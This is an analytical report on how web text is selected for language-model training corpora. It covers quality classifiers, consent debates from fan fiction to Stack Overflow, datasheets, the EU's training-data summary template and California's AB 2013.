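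A quality classifier scores each page by how closely it resembles examples of the text that the dataset's builders want. The builders can then discard pages that score below a cutoff, or sort the pages into tiers and repeat the highest-scoring ones.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) introduced FineWeb, a cleaned Common Crawl corpus, and FineWeb-Edu, a subset that a classifier selected for educational quality. DCLM-Baseline, another 2024 corpus, used a general quality classifier. A person still decides what counts as good text, but does so by choosing the classifier's training examples, before seeing any of the pages it will accept or reject.

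Those examples can be narrow. For a multilingual classifier, *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) took some of its wanted examples from instructions with answers, conversations with assistants, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers use to test models. The unwanted examples were random web pages, which the paper assumed were mostly "boilerplate, informal prose, or noise", so a classifier trained this way learns to give pages lower scores for sounding conversational.

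*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines "quality" as a page's predicted usefulness in pretraining, which is only a proxy for later test scores. The study ran ten classifiers on Common Crawl pages and gave each web host the median score of its documents. A crawler that followed such scores could skip a site before anyone had looked at its better pages.

Teams now use experiments to choose their classifiers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares classifiers by using each one to divide the same English web text into quality tiers, repeating the higher tiers on the same schedule, and comparing the resulting models. Its twenty-tier framework comes from *Olmo 3*, for which the Allen Institute applied its quality cut within each topic. The gardener's blight post is therefore ranked against other pages on its topic rather than against physics lectures, which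 gives it a better chance of inclusion than a single cutoff for the whole web would.

Scoring pages makes consent harder even to discuss. Gao and colleagues could ask whether the writers in each of their 22 sources had consented, but there is no comparable step for asking this when pages are scored individually. *BLOOM* notes that this style of collection usually loses the provenance and authorship of individual items.

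Choosing sources by hand also introduces bias. ROOTS relied on medium and large digital collections, which Laurençon and colleagues admit over-represent privileged voices. Among the websites its participants proposed, the project discarded any domain with less than 2 MB of text after cleaning, so the gardener's blog would probably have been excluded even if somebody had nominated it.

### Forums, fiction and personal writing

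Forum posts have been most likely to be included when they look like answers. For the training text that accompanied The Stack v2, Lozhkov and colleagues had a language model rate 20,000 question-and-answer pairs from Stack Overflow, a programming forum. They used the top half to train a classifier, which then helped select 11.4 million questions with their answers. They also kept discussions of software problems on GitHub, mostly those with at least two participants, and replaced the usernames with numbers. The quality classifier in *Olmo 3* was trained partly on forum explanations, so a clear explanation of potato blight in a forum thread should score well, but a long argument about who caused the blight probably would not.

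ROOTS had a more permissive approach to forums. Its builders noticed that slang, emoji and user details made forum text statistically different from the rest, but they mostly kept such outliers to represent the diverse uses of text.

Open corpora gradually lost their dedicated sources of fiction. The Pile had Books3, and Dolma had public-domain books, which avoid the copyright problem but are mostly old. In *Olmo 3*'s main mix, stories appear only as web pages or within other sources. FineWeb-Edu's classifier selects for educational value, and short stories and diary entries are rarely written to teach. C4's much cruder rules also excluded some literary writing, because they removed lines without sentence-ending punctuation, which most lines of verse lack.

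These rules fairly clearly tend to exclude this kind of writing, but it is hard to say how much disappeared, because builders usually break their corpora down by source or topic. A category such as "web pages" can include a bereavement diary, a fan's novel and a washing machine manual. A story can also score well by chance if it resembles the wanted examples.

### Inherited decisions in Open-1B

Many builders now start from other people's corpora and so inherit their inclusion rules. *DataOrchestra* (2026) lists C4 and FineWeb among six widely used public corpora, so the word list used to filter C4 in 2019 still affects what text new projects have to work with.

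Open-1B, a small model that the company Gensyn released in September 2026, is an especially clear example because its builders published the full training text and made every training step exactly repeatable on ordinary hardware (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, *OPEN-1B*, 2026). Its corpus of 450.5 billion tokens is 80% web text (66.7% from DCLM-Baseline and 13.3% from FineWeb-Edu), 12% code from The Stack v2, and 8% scientific and mathematical text.

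Donaghy and colleagues write that they relied on the quality pipelines of these earlier releases "rather than re-filtering", but they did make some selections of their own. They kept the FineWeb-Edu documents that the existing classifier had given an educational score of at least 3, about a quarter of the total. From The Stack v2 they took only permissively licensed files, reversing that dataset's broader rule for inclusion. They say the model saw no document twice, but they did not check for pages that appear in both web sources, so a page selected by both earlier teams could have been repeated.

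They also call all four sources "permissively licensed", which can be true of the datasets as compilations but not of the hundreds of millions of web pages in them.

An outsider can thus verify that a particular page was used in a particular step of Open-1B's training. To find out why the page was included, they have to go back to the builders of DCLM-Baseline and then to the examples that trained their classifier, and they may find that no one made a decision about that page.

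A dataset's record of opt-outs can become outdated in the same way. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model trained partly on StarCoderData, a processed version of the first Stack. StarCoderData reflects removal requests only up to 9 February 2023, so a developer who opted out in autumn 2023 may still have code in the training data of a 2026 model.

### What builders' records leave out

Dataset builders do not always explain their choices. The Google researchers explained why they wanted to remove offensive pages, but not why they chose that word list. BigCode did not explain why it included unlicensed code in The Stack v2, which matters more because outsiders cannot tell whether it took legal advice, wanted more data, or both.

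It is also often unclear who made a decision. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes datasheets and similar documents as "curated and static", since teams typically compile them by hand for a release. Technical logs are more detailed but often omit who approved a change and why. The paper proposes a tamper-evident log that would record approvals and exceptions for particular data sources as they happen.

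BigCode published more about its governance than most projects, including the names of its steering committee members. But ServiceNow had spent several months collecting and filtering the GitHub code before the project officially launched. Membership was then open only to people with a professional research background, so developers without one could ask to have their code removed from the dataset but had no vote on its rules.

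Mistakes appear in the record only if somebody notices them. Laurençon and colleagues reported their GPL bug, and Kocetkov and colleagues reported their mislabelled licences after others had pointed them out. Rejected text is even harder to check. BigCode lets only the project's stewards see the full GitHub collection from which it made The Stack, although anyone can fetch the April 2019 crawl and see what C4's rules removed.

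## The arguments over whose permission is needed

The builders of the Pile, ROOTS and The Stack all considered consent, but from different people, ranging from website hosts to individual programmers. The wider debate has four main positions: that public text needs no permission, that its use is acceptable if people can opt out, that only prior agreement counts, and that communities or collecting bodies should decide or be paid. Some participants hold more than one position. Common Crawl, for instance, defends a right to analyse public text and also accepts opt-outs.

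### Reading needs no permission

Common Crawl (2024) argued for free use in a submission to the British government. It said that copyright has never regulated reading, and that people have always learned from old works in order to write new ones. Software that analyses text does the same and copies it only as an intermediate step. On this view, the copy is irrelevant unless the output reproduces protected expression, so the right to read should include a "right to mine". Tori Noble of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, wrote in Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025): "You shouldn't need a permission slip to read a webpage". Rich Skrenta, who runs Common Crawl, told a reporter that "the robots are people too", according to PPC Land.

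In 2024 some programmers protested a deal between OpenAI and Stack Overflow, the site where they had answered each other's questions for free. A reader of OSnews called their objection "hostile to openness" and asked why information should be open for every purpose except AI.

This argument explains why nobody expects a search engine, or a linguist counting verbs, to ask every author for permission. It fits an open corpus less well, because the corpus consists of copies that anyone can download, and someone who reads a blog doesn't hand out copies of it. The argument is also mainly about copyright. In *The Great Scrape*, the law scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog reply that public availability does not exempt anyone from privacy law, and that scraping conflicts with nearly all of that law's main principles, including consent and limits on secondary use.

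EPIC, an American privacy group, adds that OpenAI objected to unauthorised use of its own data in its dispute with the Chinese developer DeepSeek. That is embarrassing for OpenAI, but it doesn't show whether the company is wrong about its use of other people's data or about other people's use of its data.

### Use unless someone objects

The Organization for Transformative Works (OTW) is the non-profit behind Archive of Our Own (AO3), a site with more than 15 million fan works. According to OTW's *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*, its legal committee told the US Copyright Office that users should be able to opt out of AI training sets. OTW also said it could not simply block every scraper because AI companies often collect data with the same techniques as search engines and academic researchers. Common Crawl wants developers rather than archives to apply any opt-outs. Archives would then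 stay complete, and writers would still control whether anyone trained on their work.

An opt-out lets writers who object have their text excluded, and nobody has to trace the writers who don't object. But it works only if the right person objects and the objection is applied to every copy of the text.

Permission to use online writing, or refusal of it, often comes from someone other than the writer. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) points out that the people who maintain a website and control its robots.txt file often don't own the material on it. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) found that one platform's default setting produced about three quarters of the opt-outs in lists of Czech and Slovak websites. Someone who blogs on such a platform may have opted out without knowing it, so counts of website restrictions are a poor measure of what writers want.

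Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* that nobody can apply an opt-out to every copy of a work or to every AI system. An opt-out also comes too late for a model that has already learned from the text, and for later models trained on that model's output. Skrenta (2025) explains in *Setting the Record Straight* that Common Crawl can't edit its archive files after publication. It filters the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its search tools, but this doesn't change the files developers already have.

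A host can also stop contributors from withdrawing their posts. When some Stack Overflow users tried to delete theirs in protest, the company suspended their accounts, citing terms under which contributions are "perpetually and irrevocably licensed to Stack Overflow". One contributor quoted by ITPro planned to "delete/deface my answers one by one". ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit* reports that Stack Overflow's chief executive put the protesters in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users. The low number may mean that most users were content, but the suspensions also gave others a good reason to keep quiet.

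### Asking first

Fan writers replied to the Organization for Transformative Works (OTW)'s statement in the comments. One of them, azimuthal, wrote that an opt-out makes writers responsible for preventing their own exploitation, even though many don't know about it and some have died. Azimuthal thought OTW should have asked only for "clear and ethical OPT IN".

The argument for opt-in consent is strong. Silence is evidence of agreement only if people know they have been asked, and most people who wrote on the web before 2020 had no idea that anyone would ask. An opt-in rule also makes whoever wants the text responsible for getting permission. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) recommends opt-in as the standard for training on private messages, and warns against treating consent to a messaging service as consent to its AI features.

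Critics reply that even explicit consent may mean little. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) objects that consent forms assume people can understand every fact that matters to their choice. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) raises a similar worry about training, since people may authorise systems that later restrict their options or imitate them in ways they dislike. These objections suggest that consent isn't sufficient, but they don't make it unnecessary.

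Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI also think a single yes or no is too crude, because it covers every future use of the model. They propose that software also check each request to the model against conditions set by the rights holder. A singer could allow imitations for teaching but forbid them in advertisements. This might work well for people whose names or styles users ask for. It would do little for the gardener, whose post contributes slightly to a model's answers about potato blight but whose name will never appear in a request.

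### FicSim's ninety stories

For *FICSIM*, Johnson, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) asked permission before using long stories to test whether models can judge how similar two works are in plot, theme or style. To reduce the chance that models had already seen the stories, they chose fan fiction begun and finished after December 2022, when AO3 asked Common Crawl to stop collecting its pages.

AO3 has no private messages, and its writers rarely publish contact details, so the researchers left a public comment on each story they wanted, with a link to a fuller explanation on Reddit. Their university's ethics board approved this approach. Writers who agreed signed a consent form. The researchers promised not to criticise the stories or look for personal information, and they replaced pseudonyms with numbers. They also promised to remove any story on request, at any time and for any reason, and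 to monitor the removal form forever. After consulting members of fan communities, they ruled out training models on the stories and required anyone who downloads the dataset to agree not to do so either.

They had reason to expect distrust. In a 2023 survey by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, 96% of authors opposed training on their work without explicit consent. (The Guild campaigns on the issue, so its respondents may not be typical.)

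Johnson and colleagues collected 90 stories from 46 fandoms, between 10,001 and 488,772 words long. All are in English, because the researchers had to be able to write to each author. AO3 then temporarily suspended their account for spam. They had posted the same introductory message each time, as their ethics protocol required, and an AO3 support member had told them that comments were an appropriate method. Their appeal failed, and when the suspension ended they stopped collecting to avoid increasing tension with fan writers. They advise others against repeating the process exactly. They don't report how many writers they approached or how many hours it took, so readers can't calculate the refusal rate or the average time per story.

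*Olmo 3*'s main training mix drew on 35 million web documents for every story in FicSim, and no team could leave that many comments asking for permission. But much of the difficulty for FicSim's team came from being outsiders without a proper way to reach the writers. AO3 itself could ask millions of people with little effort by adding a question about AI training to the form that writers fill in when they post a story, though this would miss everyone who had already left the site.

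Even this careful procedure left the writers relying on trust. The researchers ran some tests through commercial services, which at the time had policies against keeping such text for training. The dataset's licence bans training but otherwise lets people copy, change and sell the stories, which is surprising in a community that mostly insists on sharing work without profit. A writer who withdraws can have a story removed from the official dataset, but not from copies that people have already downloaded.

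### Communities, libraries and payment

A community can sometimes speak for its members. In *Fandom Draws the Line*, Dawn Felagund and Grundy describe how they and their fellow moderators made an AI policy for the Silmarillion Writers' Guild, an archive of fan works about Tolkien. In May 2023 the moderators took less than seven hours to agree on a ban on AI-generated works. They then gave members two weeks to comment, received hundreds of comments and revised the draft twice. The policy is mainly about what people may post, but members also made clear that they didn't want AI learning from their work.

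AO3's users were sending OTW much the same message, but OTW decided to accept AI-generated works because its mission is to preserve all fan works. Dawn Felagund and Grundy think it makes no more sense to call AO3's ten million users a community than to speak of "the community of Sweden". In *Comment on AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*, a fan complains that OTW's legal chair spoke to the Copyright Office without first surveying the people she represented. A collective answer is only as reliable as the organization that gives it, and few organizations that speak for millions of writers have asked those writers what they want.

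Many professional writers want a licensing deal. "We're suing for control and compensation," said Mary Rasenberger, who heads the Authors Guild, in Publishers Weekly (2025). She expected AI companies to use books one way or another and wanted them to pay. Money could reach book authors through their contracts, agents and publishers, but forum users have none of these, so the platform gets the money. Greenhalgh, an occasional contributor whose answers the company can sell, objects to this in *Stack Exchange and digital labor*. On OpenAI's forum, participants in *Solidarity Protest For the Stack Overflow community* proposed networks that would share revenue with the people who wrote the posts.

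Payments for the use of works in training might disappoint the people who receive them. Hutiri and colleagues note that a work's value to people doesn't directly determine its value to a model, and that a developer can train later models on synthetic text without needing the original again.

The librarian Dan Cohen would prefer libraries to lead the work on a shared collection of books. They have bought their copies lawfully, have long experience with copyright, and take consent, credit and compensation seriously. Creative Commons' *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training* (2024) discusses the possible contents and terms of such a collection. But owning a book doesn't give a library the author's consent, so libraries would still have to ask authors or rely on a legal exception.

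### Whether consent rules favour large firms

Many people who build open models fear that strict rules would leave the technology to a few companies. *EleutherAI* (2022), the group's account of its history, says its volunteers wanted a capable model that the public could use and study, so that the dangers of such models would not stay hidden. Shawn Presser made Books3 for a similar reason. According to Literary Hub's *Alex Reisner on Covering Books3 and Fighting Piracy*, he wanted people other than rich corporations to have training data as good as OpenAI's.

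EFF argues that only the largest technology firms can afford massive licensing deals, so requiring licences for training data would protect those firms from competitors. A rights holder can also refuse to license at any price. EFF gives the example of Westlaw, a legal database that refused a small rival a licence and then sued it for copyright infringement; the lawsuit put the rival out of business.

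Currier (2025), a copyright blogger, replies that letting "Big Tech" skip permission also gives wealthy companies an unfair advantage, at the expense of writers and artists. He is right that free text doesn't make developers equal, since those with the most computing power can do the most with it. But EFF has the better argument about competition between developers, because a licence fee that a large company can easily afford can stop a small one from starting.

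That argument is about fees and refusals, but consent rules don't have to involve either. Respecting a robots.txt file costs almost nothing. Biderman's *Building Public Data for LLMs* describes EleutherAI's work on a dataset of openly licensed text and a model trained only on it. That work involves no deal with a publisher. A law could also treat small developers differently, as the EU's text-and-data-mining exception already does for research organisations. EleutherAI asked for something similar when it complained that a draft of the EU's AI Act didn't distinguish between technology giants, non-profit groups and hobbyists.

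Evidence that data rules decide who can compete is thin. The American think tank ITIF reports in *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* (2026) that organisations in the United States produced 40 notable foundation models in 2025, compared with 15 in China and three in the EU. ITIF suggests that access to training data may be one of several causes. These totals alone can't separate the effect of data rules from the effects of investment, computing power or the number of researchers.

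### Missing authors and people named in the text

If the gardener died in 2015 and left no address for an heir, a builder could still use the blog under a right to read or an opt-out rule. An opt-in rule would exclude it, along with most old forum threads, until the copyright expires. Azimuthal considers that the right result, since the dead can't agree. A builder might answer that they can't object either, and that excluding their work would bias a corpus towards organisations that are easy to contact. Collective decisions wouldn't help with an abandoned blog, because no community inherits it. They help where a community clearly exists, as with the folk songs Hutiri and colleagues mention, which have no traceable creator and which the communities that cherish them may not regard as anyone's property.

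All four positions serve people poorly when they appear in text that somebody else wrote. The neighbour whom the gardener complained about can't edit the blog's robots.txt file, and the gardener's opt-in wouldn't count as the neighbour's consent. An authors' society represents only authors, and the right to read doesn't protect the neighbour. Ziems and colleagues note that many people whose data is in web corpora are not aware of it, so they have no occasion to object. Asking everyone named in a corpus is impossible, so a builder who cares about these people needs some other way to judge what is fair to them.

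### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argues that information carries the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, distinguishes norms of appropriateness, which govern what people may reveal in a setting, from norms of distribution, which govern where it may go next. A patient properly tells a doctor about an illness but has no reason to mention a salary. Most patients wouldn't mind if the doctor then consulted a colleague, but they would object if the doctor sold the same facts to a marketing company (*Bit by Bit*, "Privacy").

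*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) applies the theory to training text. It lists five features of an information flow, and changing any of them can alter what people reasonably expect. Here are the five features for three kinds of text that could end up in a corpus.

| | Question in a public support chat | Fan story under a pseudonym | Leaked email |
|---|---|---|---|
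| Subject | The person with the problem | Invented characters, and indirectly the writer | The correspondents and anyone they mention |
| Sender | The same person | The writer, under another name | An employee or friend |
| Intended recipient | Helpers, and later readers with the same problem | Other fans | One person or a few |
| Type of information | Technical details, sometimes personal ones | Fiction, sometimes intimate | Work, opinions, private matters |
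| Terms of sharing | Open, so that others can learn from the answer | Free to read; ask before reusing; give credit; no profit | In confidence |

Training a model to answer technical questions arguably continues the purpose of a public support chat. If someone pasted in a home address by mistake, the address should still be removed. A conversation with a private help desk is different, because the customer wrote only to get a problem solved and didn't expect anyone else to read it.

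The fan story is public, but training a commercial model on it goes against the norms its writer relied on. Dawn Felagund and Grundy explain that fans who borrow a novelist's characters freely are scrupulous about asking one another's permission and giving credit, which they admit some people find ironic. Nissenbaum's theory fits the story imperfectly because it concerns personal information, and a tale about elves contains little of that. The theory gives clear grounds for protecting the identity behind the writer's pseudonym, but extending it to the story itself means treating rules about creative credit as privacy rules.

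The leak broke the terms on which the email was shared, and adding the email to a corpus breaks them again, even though anyone can now download it. Archivists have long dealt with a similar problem in private letters. Bingo (2011), in *Of Provenance and Privacy*, discusses the papers of Lord Kinross, a travel writer whose friends had written him intimate confessions. Some of the letters came from gay men who were still alive when archivists processed the collection and who may not have been open about their sexuality. Bingo thinks archivists should provide access by default and justify any restriction. He also sees options between opening and closing a collection, such as waiting some years or letting researchers read the letters on site without putting them online.

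Nissenbaum warned that her theory can be too conservative, since some norms deserve to be broken. Freedom-of-information laws, for example, disturbed officials' expectations of secrecy and did a lot of good. So when a new flow of information breaks a norm, she also asks how it affects fairness, power and people's welfare, and whether it serves or damages the purposes of the original setting. A journalist can justify using a leaked email by the fraud it exposes, but a developer who wants examples of how people write emails needs a different justification, and could get examples from volunteers.

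The theory also requires someone to know the norms. *Position* (2025) reviews attempts to apply it to language models and finds that researchers are often vague about what the norms are, or substitute laws and crowdsourced preferences for them. There may be no settled norm for training, because people who posted in 2010 had no expectations about language models.

Bingo advises grouping a collection's documents by the roles and relationships that produced them and judging each group, since nobody has time to read every letter. This would work much better for a corpus of named sources like the Pile, where a private mailbox would stand out, than for one made of individually scored web pages.

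## What developers disclose: datasheets and legally required summaries

To judge whether a corpus uses someone's text fairly, people need to know where the text came from and what the writer agreed to. Researchers have designed several voluntary standard forms for recording this. The European Union and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, though neither law covers everything in the voluntary forms.

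### Datasheets and related formats

In 2018 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and six colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like those for electronic components, which list details such as the voltage a capacitor tolerates. At the time, people who downloaded a dataset often had no comparable information about it.

The final version of "Datasheets for Datasets" has seven groups of questions for dataset builders. The first covers their motivation, including who paid for the work. The second covers composition, which includes the items in the dataset, any known errors, and any confidential or sensitive material. The third covers how the builders collected the data and whether the people concerned knew and agreed. The other four cover preprocessing (how the builders cleaned the data), suitable and unsuitable uses, distribution (including licences), and maintenance (who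 will correct mistakes, and how).

Other formats have narrower purposes. Data statements, which the linguist Emily Bender and the information scientist Batya Friedman proposed in 2018, record the dialect, age and background of the people whose language is in a dataset, and the situation in which they spoke or wrote. That works for recorded interviews, but nobody has these facts about the writers of billions of web pages. Data cards, which researchers at Google introduced in 2022, are structured summaries that start with the main facts and let readers go on to more detail. Croissant, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, is a machine-readable format that records a dataset's files, structure and licence in a standard vocabulary. A program can use it to find the licence but can't verify that the licence is correct.

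Developers who postpone documentation can end up with datasets that are undocumented and too large to document afterwards, a situation that Bender, Gebru and their co-authors called "documentation debt" in 2021. Recording each page's source during a download takes almost no effort, but recovering it later for the Pile's 211 million documents could be impossible.

### The Pile's datasheet

Biderman and colleagues dated the Pile's datasheet January 2022, a year after EleutherAI released the data. They used a version of the form that has a separate group of legal and ethical questions. Their answers to most of that group, in shortened form, were:

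| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did an ethics board review the project? | No formal review, because EleutherAI has no such board |
| Did anyone notify the people in the data? | No |
| Did those people consent? | It varies by component |
| Could they later withdraw their consent? | No |
| Did anyone analyse the possible effects on them? | No |
| Does the dataset contain confidential data? | None that the builders know of |
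| Is it possible to identify individuals? | "Not applicable" |
| Does it contain sensitive data, for example on health or religion? | The builders expect so but do not know how much |

EleutherAI deserves some credit for plainly admitting four things it had not done. But the form gives developers little reason to explain a "no", because most of these questions ask for details only after a "yes" ("If so, please describe"). The datasheet therefore doesn't explain why EleutherAI notified nobody, or whether it could have offered participants in the 831,198 Hacker News threads a way to withdraw.

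The answer about confidential data is wrong, because the question lists the content of people's non-public communications as an example of such data, and the Pile contains the Enron emails. Biderman and colleagues add that they are not distributing any confidential data that was "previously inaccessible", since everything in the Pile was already on the internet. That is true of the Enron emails, but a job applicant's message to Enron was still a private message after a regulator had published it.

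"Not applicable" is an even stranger answer to the question about identifying individuals, because the Pile includes court opinions and signed emails. It also conflicts with the next answer, in which the builders say they expect the dataset to contain sensitive information.

Some of the mistakes look like the result of haste. Two entries, for PhilPapers and Hacker News, still contain the placeholder "[date]". The entry on who funded the medical grant abstracts begins with a statement that EleutherAI scraped PhilPapers. The datasheet gives 1 September 2020 as the end of all data collection, but the Hacker News posts run to about 20 September. Each mistake is minor on its own, but readers can't easily tell which of the other answers anyone checked.

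The datasheet form has a gap in its coverage of provenance. Its question about information missing from individual items excludes anything removed on purpose. The builders had deliberately stripped metadata from the dataset's components, so they could correctly answer that they knew of nothing missing.

The Pile's datasheet is most useful where the builders admit what they don't know. They write that they don't know how the film subtitles or the court opinions were collected, and that they have "no idea" how representative any component is. They also say the Pile is too large for anyone to check systematically that every text is what it purports to be, which is an example of documentation debt. A company deciding whether to use the subtitles would therefore know that it has to investigate their origin itself.

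### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task) to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form they must use. The summary covers all data used from pretraining to post-training, whether or not it is copyrighted. Providers of open-source models must publish one too.

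The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

How much a provider must disclose depends on the kind of data:

| Kind of data | What the provider must disclose |
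|---|---|
| Public datasets, including Common Crawl | The name of, and a link to, each dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type (text, images and so on); a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and of what type |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Pages the provider crawled itself | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of website, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
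| Data from users | Whether the provider trained on it, and which services it came from |
| Synthetic data | Which models generated it |

Smaller companies need only list the top 5% of domain names or the top 1,000, whichever is fewer. Providers must also describe how they respected opt-outs from text and data mining and how they removed illegal content.

Providers report the size of their text data much more vaguely, by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. The middle box covers a ten-thousandfold range, so the small model Open-1B, with its 450.5 billion tokens, would fall in the same box as *Olmo 3*'s main mix of nearly 6 trillion. Providers also don't have to give the proportions of the mix, so a reader may learn that a model was trained on a certain collection but not whether that collection supplied 4% of the text or 40%.

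The Commission counts any pre-packaged collection as one dataset. A developer who trained on the Pile would therefore name the Pile and link to it, but would not have to mention Books3 or the Enron emails. Readers would need to know what the Pile contained to identify those sources, so in this case the legally required summary depends on voluntary documentation.

The gardener from the earlier sections may want to know whether a model was trained on the post about potato blight. If the developer used Common Crawl and named the snapshot, the gardener could look the blog up in the archive's index. If the developer crawled the web itself, its summary would list the blog only if it were among the top tenth of sites by amount of content, which is unlikely for an amateur's blog. The European Commission recommends that, when rights holders ask, providers tell them whether they trained on protected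 works from an unlisted domain, but it doesn't require this.

The Commission accepts very limited disclosure about licensed data because the rights holders, as parties to the agreements, already know about them. This reasoning makes sense for a newspaper that has sold its archive, but less so for forum users, whose platform may have sold access to their posts without asking them.

The template contains no question about whether anyone notified the people in the data or obtained their consent. The Commission notes that the summary doesn't replace data-protection law's rules on what companies must tell people. Still, a company can complete the compulsory summary without addressing the questions to which EleutherAI answered "no".

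Open Future, which had drafted its own blueprint for the template, found the blueprint's categories of data in the final version but not its level of detail. Its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* objects that the AI Office replaced precise figures for size and composition with broad ranges. The Commission justified the ranges as protecting trade secrets. That is a plausible reason to hide the exact mix of data, which developers find through costly experiments, but a much weaker reason to make the size bands so wide.

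### California's AB 2013 and the challenge to it

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets since 1 January 2026. The law covers systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones, and has no exemption for small companies or open-weight models, according to the newsletter Popular AI (*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). It does exempt some systems for security, aviation and defence.

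The law lists twelve topics but provides no form like the EU's. Developers must identify the sources or owners of their datasets, describe the types of data and how the datasets serve the system's purpose, and give the number of data points, which may be a range or, in some cases, an estimate. They must also disclose when they collected the data, how they cleaned it, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether they used synthetic data.

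Two further topics are whether the datasets contain material protected by intellectual property rights and whether they contain personal information. For any corpus built from the open web, the answer to both is almost certainly yes, so a writer learns little from the answer without also knowing which works or which people are included.

The law doesn't require developers to list individual works. It also sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law. Developers may offer little detail. OpenAI's disclosure, for example, describes the data for all the company's systems together, in broad groups, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. That date is when OpenAI began collecting works, not when people made them, so an artist can't conclude from it that a work published in 2017 was left out.

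xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to stop the state from enforcing AB 2013 against it. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) dates the complaint to 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The company argues that the law compels it to speak, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts, and that forcing it to reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation. It also considers the law too vague. Even a partial account of its sources, xAI says, could help rivals decide what data to collect.

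California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, and that xAI hasn't identified any specific trade secret it would have to publish. The choice of legal test matters because under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, the state would have to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. Courts are more lenient about factual disclosures in commerce, such as labels. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute, a free-speech organization, supports a more lenient test and finds no undue burden on xAI.

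On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer what would limit the state's power to demand information. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and developers must comply in the meantime. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so the ruling will not settle the constitutional questions.

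xAI's two main complaints pull somewhat against each other. If the law is so vague that a few general phrases satisfy it, then the company can comply without giving away anything valuable. xAI has in fact published a disclosure that names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. The trade-secret argument would be much stronger against a law that required detailed lists.

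In 2025 the California State Assembly passed AB 412, which would go further by letting copyright owners ask a developer whether it had trained on their works. The state Senate postponed its decision until 2026.

### How developers have complied

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gave an average score of 15% for basic facts about data, covered models from the first half of 2025, before the EU began requiring training-data summaries. The best evidence since then comes from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which searches for these summaries and grades them.

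*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) breaks the template into 242 checks, such as whether the provider gives its name and whether it gives a contact address. An evaluator scores each check as 1 (sufficient), 0.5 (partly sufficient) or 0 (insufficient), and more important checks count for more. Some checks measure transparency, meaning whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Others measure usefulness, meaning whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it. Evaluators skip checks that don't apply, so a provider that used no synthetic data doesn't lose marks for not describing any.

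A January 2026 search found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It found four from other developers, plus a file about Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, an open collaboration | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
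| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Apertus's developers filled in every field, including those that didn't apply. In the Phi-4 file, Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Phi-4 scored low, but Microsoft had not labelled the file a public summary, and because it released the model before August 2025, it has until August 2027 to publish one.

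The exact percentages should be read with some caution because the published overall scores don't match Blankvoort and colleagues' description of them as averages of the section scores. The plain average for Apertus's transparency would be 95.2%. On usefulness, plain averages would put Bielik (83%) well ahead of SmolLM3 (70%), but the published scores put it behind. Differences in weighting may explain the mismatch. The gap between Phi-4 and the other four is far too large for the mismatch to matter, but the order of those four is less certain.

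A provider can also score high while naming hardly any sources and telling the public little, because the lab measures how well providers fill in the form. Bria AI earned nearly 95% for usefulness because it trained its model only on licensed data, about which the EU requires very little disclosure.

Leading developers were slow to publish the required summaries. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticized major providers for releasing new models without meeting even the template's reduced standard. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), an article in Tech Policy Press, still found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI some months after the duty took effect, but before anyone could enforce it.

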